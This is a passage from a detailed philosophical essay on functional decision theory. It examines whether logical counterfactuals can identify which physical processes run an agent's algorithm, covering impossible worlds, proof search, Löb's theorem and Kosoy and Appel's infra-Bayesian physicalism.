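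Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because she would also have to imagine every predictor of her real function making forecasts as if that function behaved like the other one. She would then need a way to work out how those predictors would behave, which is the original problem.

### Learning to control a copy

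Demski also doubts that causal links are always easier to discover. He imagines a robot playing the twins' game many times against an exact simulation of itself. He thinks the robot may find it easier to infer that it directly controls the copy than to work out that the two run on different computers and don't affect each other.

Suppose the robot and its copy play 20 rounds and their moves always match. If the copy were choosing by tossing a fair coin, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,048,576. A rock with labels fixed beforehand would also be unlikely to match every move, since the weather doesn't depend on the game. So over repeated rounds the robot can count the copy as an instance and exclude the rock, which the covariation test couldn't do. This answers the objection that an agent could never find her instances.

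But the result depends on how the robot chooses its moves. If the robot and its copy each toss a physical coin every round, they will match only about half the time. If the robot uses a pseudorandom number generator, a routine that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value, the copy will get the same numbers from the same starting value and match every time. Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference in their version of Death in Damascus, where Death foresees a choice based on pseudorandom numbers but has only an even chance of predicting one based on a truly random coin.

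A proper causal experiment would use the physical coin, because it breaks any link between the robot's move and other influences on the copy. The robot would then conclude, correctly, that its moves don't cause the copy's moves. It concludes that it controls the copy only if it lets its own program choose the moves in the experiment. Demski recognises a similar problem. He expects a robot that treats uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about physical events to end up with roughly the graph that functional decision theorists want, but this would be an "unprincipled accident", and the graph might not be a good one.

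The robot also never observes what happens when *f*(*x*) has a different value. Each round gives it a new situation, with a longer history of play, and it sees that the copy agrees with *f* every time. It can reasonably conclude that the copy computes *f*, and hence that the copy would have moved differently if *f*(*x*) had been different. The robot infers this covariation only after it has identified the copy. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may have only one decision to make and no rounds to learn from.

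### Could the list depend on what the agent knows?

Another reply is that many lists do pass the test, but this isn't a defect. Demski points out that Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them on new evidence, already think that a decision problem doesn't dictate a single probability distribution. Logical counterfactuals might be subjective in the same way.

An example from Chris_Leong supports this. Two people each choose A or B. A predictor knows that either of them will choose A if told that the other will choose A, or if told that the other will make the same choice. She gives one person the first message and the other person the second. Both choose A, so both messages are true. Because the two people know different things, the one who heard "the other will choose A" treats the other's choice as fixed, while the one who heard "the other will choose the same as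 you" treats it as varying with their own.

This may be a good account of what each person should hold fixed, but it is a poor account of instances. Running the same algorithm is a symmetric relation, whereas in this example the dependence goes only one way. The messages also take the place of a list, since a listener who hears "the same as you" learns what varies. In the example with the rock, the agent has no such message. Demski concedes that greater indeterminacy is still worse, even for people who are used to some. Evidence tends to bring people with different starting beliefs into agreement, but in a single decision the agent may have no evidence that favours one list over another.

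### Starting with the instances

We could also avoid the circularity by leaving undefined what it takes to run an algorithm. Rescorla treats the implementation of a computation by a physical system as a primitive concept, which we can explain and illustrate without reducing it to other concepts. He doesn't expect a non-circular analysis of it, just as he doesn't expect one of following a recipe. Chalmers had suggested that without a non-circular theory of implementation, nobody could justify the foundational role of computation in cognitive science. Rescorla replies that scientists manage without non-circular definitions of force, gravity, virus or interest rate, and he sees no reason to hold the study of computation to a higher standard.

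On his account, a system implements a computational model when the model accurately describes it, and he explains this with physical counterfactuals like the ones about the elevator. A functional decision theorist could adopt this account, decide which processes the agent's algorithm accurately describes, draw arrows from *f*(*x*) to those, and only then work out what would change. This would avoid the circularity, but the covariation test would no longer be needed to identify instances. Instances would still vary with *f*(*x*), as Levinstein and Soares say they do, but we would know this because we had already identified them as instances.

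The agent would also need a concept definite enough to base its choice on. Rescorla accepts that some computational models don't fully specify what would implement them. For instance, a program may refer to a memory location without specifying whether this means a fixed place on the chip or one that can move. He considers this harmless because an engineer can stipulate whichever meaning suits the task. But an agent in Newcomb's problem can't stipulate whether the predictor's machine would have printed something else.

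Another of Rescorla's examples raises a difficulty like MacAskill's minus sign. Two machines are physically identical, but the owners of one write numbers in base 10 and the owners of the other write them in base 13. Each machine is used to find the greatest common divisor of the numbers written "115" and "20", and as a first step each stores "15". In base 10 this is right, because 115 divided by 20 leaves a remainder of 15. In base 13 it is wrong, because the numerals stand for 187 and 26, which leave a remainder of 5, while "15" stands for 18. Rescorla concludes that only the base-10 machine runs the algorithm, because the algorithm's instructions are about numbers, not numerals.

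If we described the agent's algorithm in terms of what its states represent, a physically perfect copy could fail to run it for the same reason. The copy's printout would still match the agent's choice every time, so an agent who left the copy off her list of instances would lose money. We could describe the algorithm by its structure instead, but then we would need Chalmers's restrictions or similar ones to avoid counting rocks as running it. Rescorla doesn't claim that these restrictions settle every case.

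### Does the function come first, or the behaviour?

A more basic objection is that the covariation test reverses the order of explanation. A calculator's circuits determine what it would display for each pair of numbers, and we call it an adding machine because it would display their sum. Similarly, the physical workings of an agent's brain determine what she would choose in each situation, and *f* is the function that records those choices. If she had chosen differently, a different function would have described her. On this view, it is backwards to suppose a difference in the function and deduce a difference in the brain.

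The objection would also rule out the link between the human calculator and the alien one. On that view, if the human calculator had shown 7337, it would not have been adding correctly, and the alien one would still have shown 7336. Each machine's behavior would determine only which function describes that machine.

Functional decision theorists can reply that they don't need the function to physically cause anything. An agent's hand goes up because her decision procedure produced that output, and anyone who learns that output also learns what any faithful copy did. But the agent would still need to know which processes are faithful copies.

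The function does seem to come first in some cases. Suppose a programmer sets out to write a routine that squares numbers. She starts with the function and corrects her program until its outputs match. If 12 squared were 145, she would presumably have kept correcting the program until it printed 145. The printout depends on the function because she was trying to match it. Nobody built the human brain to match a decision function. A predictor who simulates a brain is trying to match the brain, and she would have copied it whatever function it computed.

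The objection is about the choice we faced with the calculator and the rock. When we suppose that a function has a different value, we can hold fixed either what a system does or which function it computes. We can't use the covariation test to make that choice, because the test's result depends on which one we choose.

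## Can logical counterfactuals be defined without first listing the instances?

The covariation test would stop being circular if we could work out what would change with *f*(*x*) without already knowing which processes run *f*. There are four main ways to try this: supposing that the mathematics is different, asking what we could prove from a hypothesis about *f*(*x*), treating *f*(*x*) as an unknown and using ordinary probabilities, and imagining the agent running another program. At a minimum, each approach should imply that the printout of the predictor who simulates the agent changes with *f*(*x*), while the temperature of the rock in her garden does not.

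### Worlds where the mathematics is different

Philosophers usually judge "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which she strikes the match, and asking whether it lights there. There is no possible world in which 6288 + 1048 equals 7337, so on this analysis every sentence that begins "if the sum were 7337" is trivially true, including "if the sum were 7337, the rock would melt".

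Some philosophers therefore add impossible worlds, where mathematical or logical falsehoods hold, and also rank those by similarity to our world. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, cites five such accounts, the earliest by Daniel Nolan in 1997.

Suppose the agent one-boxes in front of a perfect predictor, and consider two impossible worlds in which *f*(*x*) is "two-box". In world 1, the simulation printed "two-box" and box B is empty. In world 2, the simulation printed "one-box", as it actually did, and box B is full. World 2 matches ours in more physical details, so world 1 is closer only if we care more about preserving the fact that the predictor's computer computes *f*. In a third world, the rock is cool at noon because we preserved the "fact" that the rock computes *f* under its labels. To rank world 1 above world 3, we have to decide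 that preserving the computer's computation of *f* matters and preserving the rock's doesn't, so the ranking already contains the list of instances.

MacAskill's objection that a world with a different sum would have no atoms or electrons applies here too. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that if one mathematical truth failed, either mathematics as a whole would be radically different or every statement would be provable. Such a world would have no value, so the theory would favour whatever the agent in fact does. If she one-boxes, she would be comparing an ordinary world containing $1,000,000 with a world containing nothing, so one-boxing would look better. If she two-boxes, the same reasoning would favour two-boxing.

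Defenders of impossible worlds can reply that such a world need not contain everything that follows from what is true in it, so it can have the wrong sum and the usual atoms. But then we can no longer use logic to work out what else would differ, and the answer depends entirely on how the worlds are ranked.

Kocurek doubts that one ranking works for every purpose and suggests fitting rankings to particular applications. Artificial agents might learn which ranking earns them the most. Training them this way would probably favour a ranking on which the simulation changes and the rock doesn't. But the trained agents would actually run different programs, which the predictor would simulate, so ordinary causation would explain why that ranking earned more.

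Other accounts on Kocurek's list add nodes for mathematical facts to causal graphs. Functional decision theorists already do this, and they still have to work out where to draw the arrows.

### The probability axioms

A functional agent also needs probabilities, and Schwarz doubts that she can have any under an impossible supposition. Suppose an agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and then supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, which gives 7337 a probability of 1. But the axioms entail that the sum is 7336, and whatever a certainty entails must also have probability 1. The two incompatible sums now have a total probability of 2. She could give up the axioms, but Schwarz thinks that "all bets are off" once she is unsure whether 0 = 1. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares want to adapt a theorem by James Joyce that derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler principles, and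 that this theorem requires probabilities to stay coherent under suppositions.

Schwarz also points to proofs by contradiction, where mathematicians suppose impossible things. Someone who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows and stops at a contradiction. If an agent reasoned this way about *f*(*x*), she could conclude that two-boxing would leave the opaque box empty, that it would leave the box full, and that the box would contain a round square.

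Kocurek answers the probability problem by arguing that words such as "not" can have two meanings in a description of someone's beliefs. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept that every statement is either true or false. A theorist who does can still describe their beliefs without breaking any axiom, by using one symbol for her own "not" and another for theirs. Similarly, an agent who supposes "*A* and not *A*" gives it probability 1 in the agent's sense of "not", but its probability is still 0 in the theorist's sense, which is the one the axioms concern.

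Kocurek then treats the supposition as a shift in meaning. To suppose that *f*(*x*) is "two-box", the agent considers an interpretation on which that sentence is true, pairs it with a world, and asks what else is true there. The agent doesn't need impossible worlds, only the ordinary ability to reason about what words might have meant.

In Newcomb's problem, she could let "*f*" stand for a function *g* that matches *f* everywhere except at *x*, where its output is "two-box". If she pairs this interpretation with the actual world, the simulation still printed "one-box", because reinterpreting "*f*" doesn't change what the computer did. For the printout to change, she has to pair *g* with a world in which the computer ran *g*. But she could also pair *g* with a world in which the rock was cool. Kocurek says that only some pairs are reasonable and that context determines which, and he admits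 that the problem remains in this form. So he has an answer to the complaint about the axioms, but the choice of reasonable pairs still depends on a list of instances.

### Searching for proofs

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory. In updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every observation it might make. The paper notes that a version based on graphs would have to recognise another player's copy of the agent's algorithm even if the copy were disguised or written in a different programming language. It then describes a version that avoids this requirement.

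Let A() be the agent's program, and let E() be a program that computes the whole environment, agent included, and returns the outcome. The agent starts with the best possible outcome and, for each policy, looks for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that "if A() returns this policy, E() returns this outcome". If it finds no proof for any policy, it moves on to the next-best outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

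In Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation, E() runs the agent's program twice, once on the predictor's computer and once in front of the boxes.

| Outcome | If A() returns "one-box" | If A() returns "two-box" |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | No proof | No proof |
| $1,000,000 | Proof found, so the agent one-boxes | Not needed |

The agent could get $1,001,000 only if the two runs gave different answers, which they can't. It proves the entry for $1,000,000 by reasoning that if A() returns "one-box", the predictor's run also returned "one-box", so the predictor filled the box.

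Nobody told the agent where its program runs, so it has to find the copies through the proof. Soares and Fallenstein note that the method needs no separate way of locating the agent. The method also excludes the rock. E() computes the rock's temperature from the sun and the air, so the same temperature follows from either hypothesis about A(). The labels on the rock make no difference, because they play no part in that computation.

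This approach requires the agent to have complete programs for itself and for the world. Deciding whether a proof exists also requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that no computer could replace. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are defining a good choice rather than designing a practical procedure. Random errors are also a problem, because the agent can't prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 if the predictor's simulation sometimes fails.

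### When the output is provable

The method also breaks down when someone can prove what the program does, because in logic a false statement implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always returns "Low", in an environment that gives 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". Since we can prove that the program doesn't return "Med", we can also prove "if it returns 'Med', it gets 3", and the search may recommend "Med". They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

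The covariation test fails in the same way for an observer who has already run the agent's program and knows that it one-boxes. She can prove that if *f*(*x*) were "two-box", the simulation would have printed "two-box", and also that it would have printed "one-box". She can likewise prove that the rock would have been cool, and that it would have been warm. Everything passes the test, so an observer can use proofs to identify instances only if she can't yet prove the output.

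Soares and Fallenstein report an argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that an agent running the search on itself has some protection. Suppose the search proved that the agent won't adopt some policy. That would imply that adopting the policy leads to the best outcome, so the agent would adopt it. The search would then have proved something false, which can't happen if arithmetic is consistent.

A slightly different search has no such protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent looks for a proof that one choice pays more than the other, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

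1. Suppose that *S* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. *S* is then true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can prove *S*.
5. So *S* is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

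The agent's reasoning is valid, and further thought wouldn't correct it. Looking for short proofs first helps in this simple case, because the correct statements about the two bills have very short proofs. But if the environment is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shortest. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent could prove that one-boxing would leave it with nothing.

### The modal version

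Proof searches become manageable in provability logic, a modal logic with an operator that means "it is provable that". We allow only programs whose choices we can write as formulas about what is provable. For example, a program might cooperate in the twins' game if and only if it is provable that the other player cooperates. When two such programs meet, we can prove that if it is provable that both cooperate, then both do. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that both cooperate, and so they do. The programs needn't be written in the same language. A computer can work out the result for any formulas of this kind, so no halting oracle is necessary. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2014 paper by Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues for a restricted setting in which something like recognising copies is possible.

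But the same program also cooperates with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, since the rock provably cooperates. The program checks what the other player does, not whether that move would change if the program's own output were different. A more careful program also requires a proof that the other player would defect against a program that always defects, and the rock fails this check. However, this check swaps in a different program instead of supposing a different value of *f*(*x*), so it uses a physical counterfactual.

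An agent can also use the logic to choose, by going through the outcomes from best to worst as before. Someone then has to write the decision problem as formulas, such as "box B is full if and only if A is 'one-box'", where A stands for the agent's choice. Putting A in the predictor's formula amounts to saying that her machine runs the agent's program, a fact the original search had to discover. In the modal version, the list of instances is therefore part of the problem's description. This version also still has the difficulty with false statements, because if it is provable that A is not "two-box", it is provable that "two-box" leads to any outcome.

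### Treating the output as an unknown

An agent can know a program's code and the laws of logic without knowing what the program returns. She can then give each possible value of *f*(*x*) a probability. She might give a probability of 0.99 that the simulation printed "two-box" given that *f*(*x*) is "two-box", and 0.01 given that *f*(*x*) is "one-box", so the simulation passes the test. The rock's temperature has the same probability in both cases, so the rock fails. She has used only ordinary evidence about how the predictor's computer works and has supposed nothing she knows to be impossible.

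Conditional probabilities are also easier to implement. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases its agents on probabilities conditional on their own actions, partly because current machine-learning models estimate such probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions.

The trouble is that too many things pass. Critics of functional decision theory imagine a gene that is correlated with two-boxing, and a predictor who checks only for the gene. Suppose that half of all people carry it, that 90% of carriers two-box and that 90% of non-carriers one-box. The predictor fills box B for non-carriers. An agent who doesn't know her genes expects:

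One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So she one-boxes, although her genes were settled before she was born and two-boxing would bring her an extra $1,000 whichever gene she has. By the covariation test, even the gene is an instance of her algorithm, because the gene's probability is 0.9 if *f*(*x*) is "two-box" and 0.1 if it is "one-box". The theory is now in effect evidential decision theory, applied to the algorithm's output instead of the act.

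Counting only correlations with other algorithms would exclude the gene, but not an algorithm that tests people for the gene and fills the boxes accordingly. That algorithm's output would be correlated with *f*(*x*) just as the gene is.

More self-knowledge would help in some cases. An agent who knows she carries the gene takes both boxes, as does one who knows her nationality when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. Knowing her program is also enough if she can recognise the gene's effects in it. If she can't, she may discover which kind of program she has only by seeing what it outputs, and the correlation remains. In the termite letter case, though, knowing exactly how the scheme works doesn't help. An agent who goes by conditional probabilities still pays, so the termites would pass the test too.

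Conditional probabilities are also undefined once the agent is certain that *f*(*x*) is "one-box", because the probability of "two-box" is then zero and conditioning on it means dividing by zero. *Embedded Agency* considers making the agent choose at random now and then, so that it is never certain and can learn what each option leads to. But what it learns from random choices may be wrong for deliberate ones. In the paper's example, a job applicant has to convince an excellent judge of character that she wouldn't steal from the premises. Stealing once on a random impulse might benefit her, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but being disposed to steal would keep her from getting the job.

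The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. If an agent that normally one-boxes takes both boxes because of a random event that the simulation couldn't predict, the agent gets $1,001,000. It may conclude that two-boxing is better by $1,000, adopt two-boxing as its normal choice, and from then on find box B empty.

### Changing the program

Kocurek points out that "the agent's algorithm" has two readings, much as "the prime minister" can mean either the person who now holds the office or whoever would hold it. If the phrase refers to the particular function *f*, it is impossible for the agent's algorithm to have a different output. If it refers to whichever algorithm the agent would have, a different output is possible, because she might have had a different algorithm.

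Kocurek thinks the second reading is arguably enough for the verdicts that functional decision theorists want. If the agent's algorithm had output "two-box", she would have had a different mind, and the predictor's simulation of that mind would have printed "two-box". The rock would have been just as warm. Ordinary causation settles both the simulation's output and the rock's temperature, so nobody needs a list of instances. The second reading also suits people, who usually don't know which function describes their decisions.

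*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) contains a causal graph of this kind. One node stands for the agent's decision theory, with an arrow to the prediction, because the predictor may observe things that the theory influences, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. Another node stands for the other factors the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education, which may influence the agent's theory. In principle, an experimenter could test the arrow from the theory to the prediction by teaching people a different theory and seeing whether the predictions change.

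However, changing one agent's program differs from changing a function that several agents share. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is the same for all participants. If one participant among thousands had a different program, the prediction would presumably stay the same, and she should take both boxes. But if they all run *f* and the predictor worked out what *f* does, a different output of *f* would change the prediction for everyone, and she should take one box. The second reading also leaves out a twin who came to run the same program independently, as Schwarz's supposition about kinds of agent did.

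Under one definition of subjunctive dependence, proposed in an online discussion, a predictor depends on an agent to the extent that the predictor relies on correlations that no choice of the agent's source code could disrupt. If a designer can give a blue-eyed robot any program, installing one that one-boxes breaks the correlation between blue eyes and two-boxing, but a predictor who reads the robot's code will still be right.

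The proposer wanted to cover predictors who never learn what function the agent computes, such as one who uses the agent's past choices. A critic replied that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already covers them, because the agent made its past choices with the same decision procedure. The critic's example is a predictor who looks at 100 earlier games and predicts one-boxing if the agent one-boxed in more than half. (The agent can exploit this predictor by one-boxing in 51% of games and two-boxing in the rest. It then always finds box B full and averages $1,000,490.) The critic added that he had not yet seen a case that only the new definition covers. Only the old definition covers the independent twin, because choosing the agent's code does not affect the twin's code.

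Defenders of functional decision theory also object that an agent chooses only what its fixed program outputs, not the program itself. The best output for an agent's program can differ from the output of the best program. If a powerful being rewards only programs that pick the first option because it comes first alphabetically, and punishes any program that picks it for other reasons, then the alphabetical program is the best one to have. But a functional agent can't get the reward by choosing the first option.

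### When the agent knows its own program

Kocurek also says that the second reading stops being enough when the agent meets a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. She meets it if she remains certain that her algorithm is the same one even when she supposes that its output is different. The two readings are then equivalent, and she is again reasoning about an impossibility. Kocurek thinks few people meet this condition. Exceptions might include someone who learned her algorithm from years of therapy or brain scans, or a decision theorist convinced that she would follow a particular theory whatever it advised. The condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, the kind of agent functional decision theory was originally meant for.

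Knowing the code doesn't by itself force an agent into this position, since someone who knows a door is locked can still suppose it is open. Kocurek also notes that Counterfactual Robustness violates Nolan's proposed principle that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. On that principle, an agent who supposes that her algorithm outputs "two-box" should imagine having a different algorithm, which is possible, before imagining the same algorithm breaking the laws of mathematics.

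Suppose a robot learns that its code is "A" and then one-boxes. It later runs "A" on the same observations and again gets "one-box". To ask what would have happened had it two-boxed, it seems to need a world in which "A" returns "two-box" on those observations, which is impossible. Two proposals avoid the need for such a world.

The first view, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened. There is only the robot's uncertainty before it chose, when it could still ask what would follow from each choice, as in the proof search. On this view, the results of the covariation test depend on who applies it. For the robot while it is deliberating, the simulation changes with its choice and the rock doesn't. For an observer who has already run the code, every statement about what would follow from the other choice is trivially true, so the test can't distinguish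 the simulation from the rock.

On the second proposal, the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had two-boxed, its code would have been different, say "B", and it would have read "B" when it looked. The predictor would have had a copy of "B", and her simulation would have printed "two-box". This scenario is possible and can be described without a list of instances, but the code must have been "B" for some reason. Perhaps the programmers wrote something different or had different aims.

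The objection is that worlds where the code is different may also differ from ours in irrelevant ways. Suppose a robot has repeatedly chosen between $5 and $10, and has learned to take the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it must imagine being a robot that takes the $5 despite what it has learned. Such robots may mostly exist in worlds where the bill in place of the $5 is usually worth $100, so taking it looks attractive. A defender of the proposal replied that it would be even stranger to imagine a program that always maximises its winnings yet picks the smaller sum.

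We could limit the difference by supposing that the code is the same as "A" except that it returns "two-box" in this one situation. But someone must have written that exception, so we still have to decide how far back the differences go.

### How much of the past changes with the program?

*When to take one box* also describes a version of the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. In this version, the lesion affects a person's decision rule. If we suppose that she had a different rule but the same lesion, her risk of cancer doesn't change, so she should smoke if she enjoys it. If we also ask why her rule would be different, the most likely answer is that her lesion was different, and then smoking looks dangerous.

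The same choice arises for the gene and also affects twins. In every case, the program must already be different when the predictor scans it.

| | Program differs, its causes stay the same | Its causes differ too | Functional decision theorists want it to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printout of a predictor who simulates the agent | Changes | Changes | Yes |
| Forecast of a predictor who checks for a gene that affects the program | Stays the same | Changes | No |
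| Choice of a twin built from the same blueprint | Stays the same | Changes | Yes |
| Choice of a twin who came to run the same program independently | Stays the same | Stays the same | Yes |

If we keep the program's causes the same, we exclude the gene, but also both twins. If we let them differ, we include the twin with the shared blueprint, but also the gene. The independent twin is excluded in both cases, because he has no causal connection with the agent's program. To include him, we would have to suppose that his program is different too, and our only reason for doing so would be that he runs the same program as the agent.

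## Is there a formal theory that detects running computations this way?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a formal theory of this kind, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. Their agent has beliefs about what programs output as well as about the physical world. A formula called the bridge transform takes those beliefs and returns the programs that the world runs. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that the universe runs a program when the physical world looks different depending on which output we suppose the program has. This is close to the covariation test, but applied to the whole universe instead of a single process.

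Kosoy and Appel wanted such a theory so that an agent could check physical theories against its observations. Physicists describe particles and fields, not what a camera records, so the agent has to find itself in the world a theory describes. Their agent does this by looking for its own source code. If a theory implies that the universe runs this code with a red room as input, the agent expects to see a red room.

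### What a hypothesis contains

The theory has three ingredients:

1. Γ (gamma) is the set of possible computational universes. Each one assigns an output to every program. In one of them, the program that adds 6288 and 1048 outputs 7336, and in another it outputs 7337.
2. Φ (phi) is the set of possible physical states. A state can be the whole history of the universe, and each hypothesis can describe it in its own terms, such as quantum fields or tennis balls.
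3. Θ (theta) is a hypothesis, which is a set of probability distributions over pairs. Each pair consists of a computational universe and a physical state.

Γ assigns outputs even to programs that run forever without outputting anything. This does no harm because nobody could ever observe that the assigned output is wrong.

A hypothesis is a set of distributions because the agent has what economists call Knightian uncertainty. Someone with ordinary uncertainty about a coin might give heads a probability of 0.5, while someone with complete Knightian uncertainty allows every probability from 0 to 1 without favouring any. She judges each option by its largest expected loss under any of these distributions. Kosoy and Appel also allow distributions that add up to less than 1, and require the set to contain every mixture and every scaled-down version of its members.

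### The definition

The bridge transform turns pairs into triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe, *x* is a physical state, and α is the set of computational universes that *x* does not rule out. If every universe in α gives a program the same output, the physical state determines that output and the program is running; otherwise, the program is at most partly running.

A distribution over these triples belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if and only if it meets two conditions:

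1. In every triple with a positive probability, *y* is in α.
2. Choose any function *s* from Γ to Γ. Replace *y* with *s*(*y*) in every triple, discard the triples in which *s*(*y*) is not in α, and delete α from the rest. Whatever function we chose, the resulting distribution over pairs belongs to Θ.

So a physical state leaves two computational universes open only if the hypothesis still allows the result when we swap one for the other. The definition is simplest when a hypothesis only lists which pairs are possible and leaves everything else completely uncertain. In that case, α can be any set of computational universes that the hypothesis allows together with *x*, as long as the set contains *y*.

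Kosoy and Appel say they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties and didn't arrive at it by thinking about swaps. One such property is that describing the physical world in more detail never rules out a program that might have been running. A later application to physics, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, says that allowing every possible swap "doesn't feel fully principled". A computational universe consists of the outputs of many separate programs, but a swap can replace all of them at once in any way. Most of that post's argument requires only that swaps can turn any computational universe into any other, so its results might still hold under a narrower definition.

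### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of a lamp that is off or on. Here are three hypotheses about them.

| Hypothesis | Possible pairs | What α can be when the lamp is off | Is the program running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp follows the unknown output | 0 with off, 1 with on | {0} | Yes |
| The lamp is off whatever the output is | 0 with off, 1 with off | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} | Not necessarily |
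| The output is 0, and the lamp may be off or on | 0 with off, 0 with on | {0} | Yes |

Under the hypothesis that the lamp follows the output, if the lamp were off and α contained both outputs, we could swap 0 for 1 and get an output of 1 with the lamp off, which the hypothesis rules out. So α can only be {0} when the lamp is off and, by the same reasoning, {1} when it is on. The program is therefore running, as we would expect if the lamp is wired to a computer.

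If the lamp is off whatever the output is, swapping 0 for 1 gives another possible pair, so α can be {0, 1} and the program need not be running. But α can also be {0}. The swap then gives an output outside α, so we discard the triple and nothing remains that could contradict the hypothesis. The definition therefore allows the program to be running but doesn't require it.

If we know the output is 0, swapping it for 1 gives an impossible pair whether the lamp is off or on. So α can only be {0}, and the formula, unlike the plain-language test, counts the program as running even though the lamp has nothing to do with it. In general, if we know what *f*(*x*) is, the formula counts *f* as running on *x* whatever physical state we look at, including the temperature of a rock.

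Kosoy and Appel notice that any claim about a program in a hypothesis counts as something the physical world has settled. They ask whether this makes it subjective whether a program is running, since a hypothesis is only what some agent believes. They tentatively suggest that it may not, because the agent is part of the physical world. If the agent's memory records that the output is 0, the output has a physical trace, and a second agent who knows what the first has learned should agree. This is a reasonable answer for the universe as a whole, but it doesn't help us decide whether the rock is an instance.

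### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

Kosoy says that if a hypothesis is a single probability distribution, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, more or less every program always counts as running. For example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. This is easy to see when the agent is certain of the program's output, but it also happens when the agent is uncertain.

Take the lamp that is always off, and an agent who gives the outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose that the lamp leaves the output open with probability 0.2. If we change the output to 0 wherever it is open, all of that 0.2 moves to 0, where it joins the cases in which the output was already settled as 0. The hypothesis gives 0 a probability of only 0.5, so those settled cases can have a probability of at most 0.3. Changing the output to 1 shows that the cases settled as 1 also have at most 0.3. The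 total is then at most 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8, but probabilities must add up to 1. They can do so only if the lamp never leaves the output open, so the program must be running. (Distributions that add up to less than 1 escape this argument, so the result is only approximate.)

An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the output doesn't have this problem. Its hypothesis also includes a distribution in which the output is certainly 0 and another in which it is certainly 1, so after either change we are still within the hypothesis.

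The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own choices. To evaluate an option, it keeps only the distributions in which its program outputs that option. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation, box B is full in the distributions it keeps for "one-box" and empty in those it keeps for "two-box", so it takes one box. Its hypothesis leaves both outputs open, so it never has to suppose anything it believes is impossible. Kosoy told Filan that agents of this kind behave more or less as functional decision theory recommends.

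If the agent were certain that it would one-box, the only distribution left for "two-box" would be an empty one that adds up to 0. The agent would then assign two-boxing an expected loss of 0, which is the best possible if losses are never negative. Kosoy calls this outcome "Nirvana". The proof search failed in a similar way once the agent's output was provable.

### Simulations that are sometimes wrong

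Kosoy and Appel also prove a result about how strongly a forecast depends on *f*(*x*), whereas the covariation test only shows whether it depends at all. Suppose a program has two possible outputs, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty between them but knows how likely each physical state is given each output. Then the highest probability that the program is not running is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions.

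For the simulation that is right 99% of the time, the distance is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the probability that *f* isn't running on *x* is at most 0.02. This distance is also the dependence, *r* − *s*, that determines whether one-boxing earns more. For a simulation that is right 60% of the time, the distance is 0.2, so the probability that *f* isn't running could be as high as 0.8.

The set α can also hold partial information about the agent's output when there are more than two possible outputs. If the predictor in the case with Death notes only that the agent will leave Damascus, α contains "Aleppo" and "Olympus" but not "Damascus", because the physical facts rule out staying but don't determine which of the other two cities the agent chooses.

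The theory also handles twins who run different programs. If the agent knows that two programs always give the same output, as bubble sort and quicksort do, then every computational universe in its hypothesis assigns them the same output. Anything that fixes one program's output therefore fixes the other's, so the agent counts either both or neither as running.

### Running somewhere in the universe

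The bridge transform lists the programs that are running but not where they run. We can test a single object by letting Φ describe only that object, but then the effects of a decision pass the test, as they did before. For instance, if Φ describes only the money in box B, the money determines *f*(*x*) just as well as the simulation does.

Kosoy doesn't think there is a fact about how many copies of a program are running. In the interview with Filan, she imagines an AI running on two servers in different rooms, which look like two copies. She then moves the servers into the same room, and finally replaces them with a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. She doesn't think anyone can say where the two copies become one. So in the theory, the universe either runs an agent's code with a given input or doesn't, and one copy counts the same as eighty.

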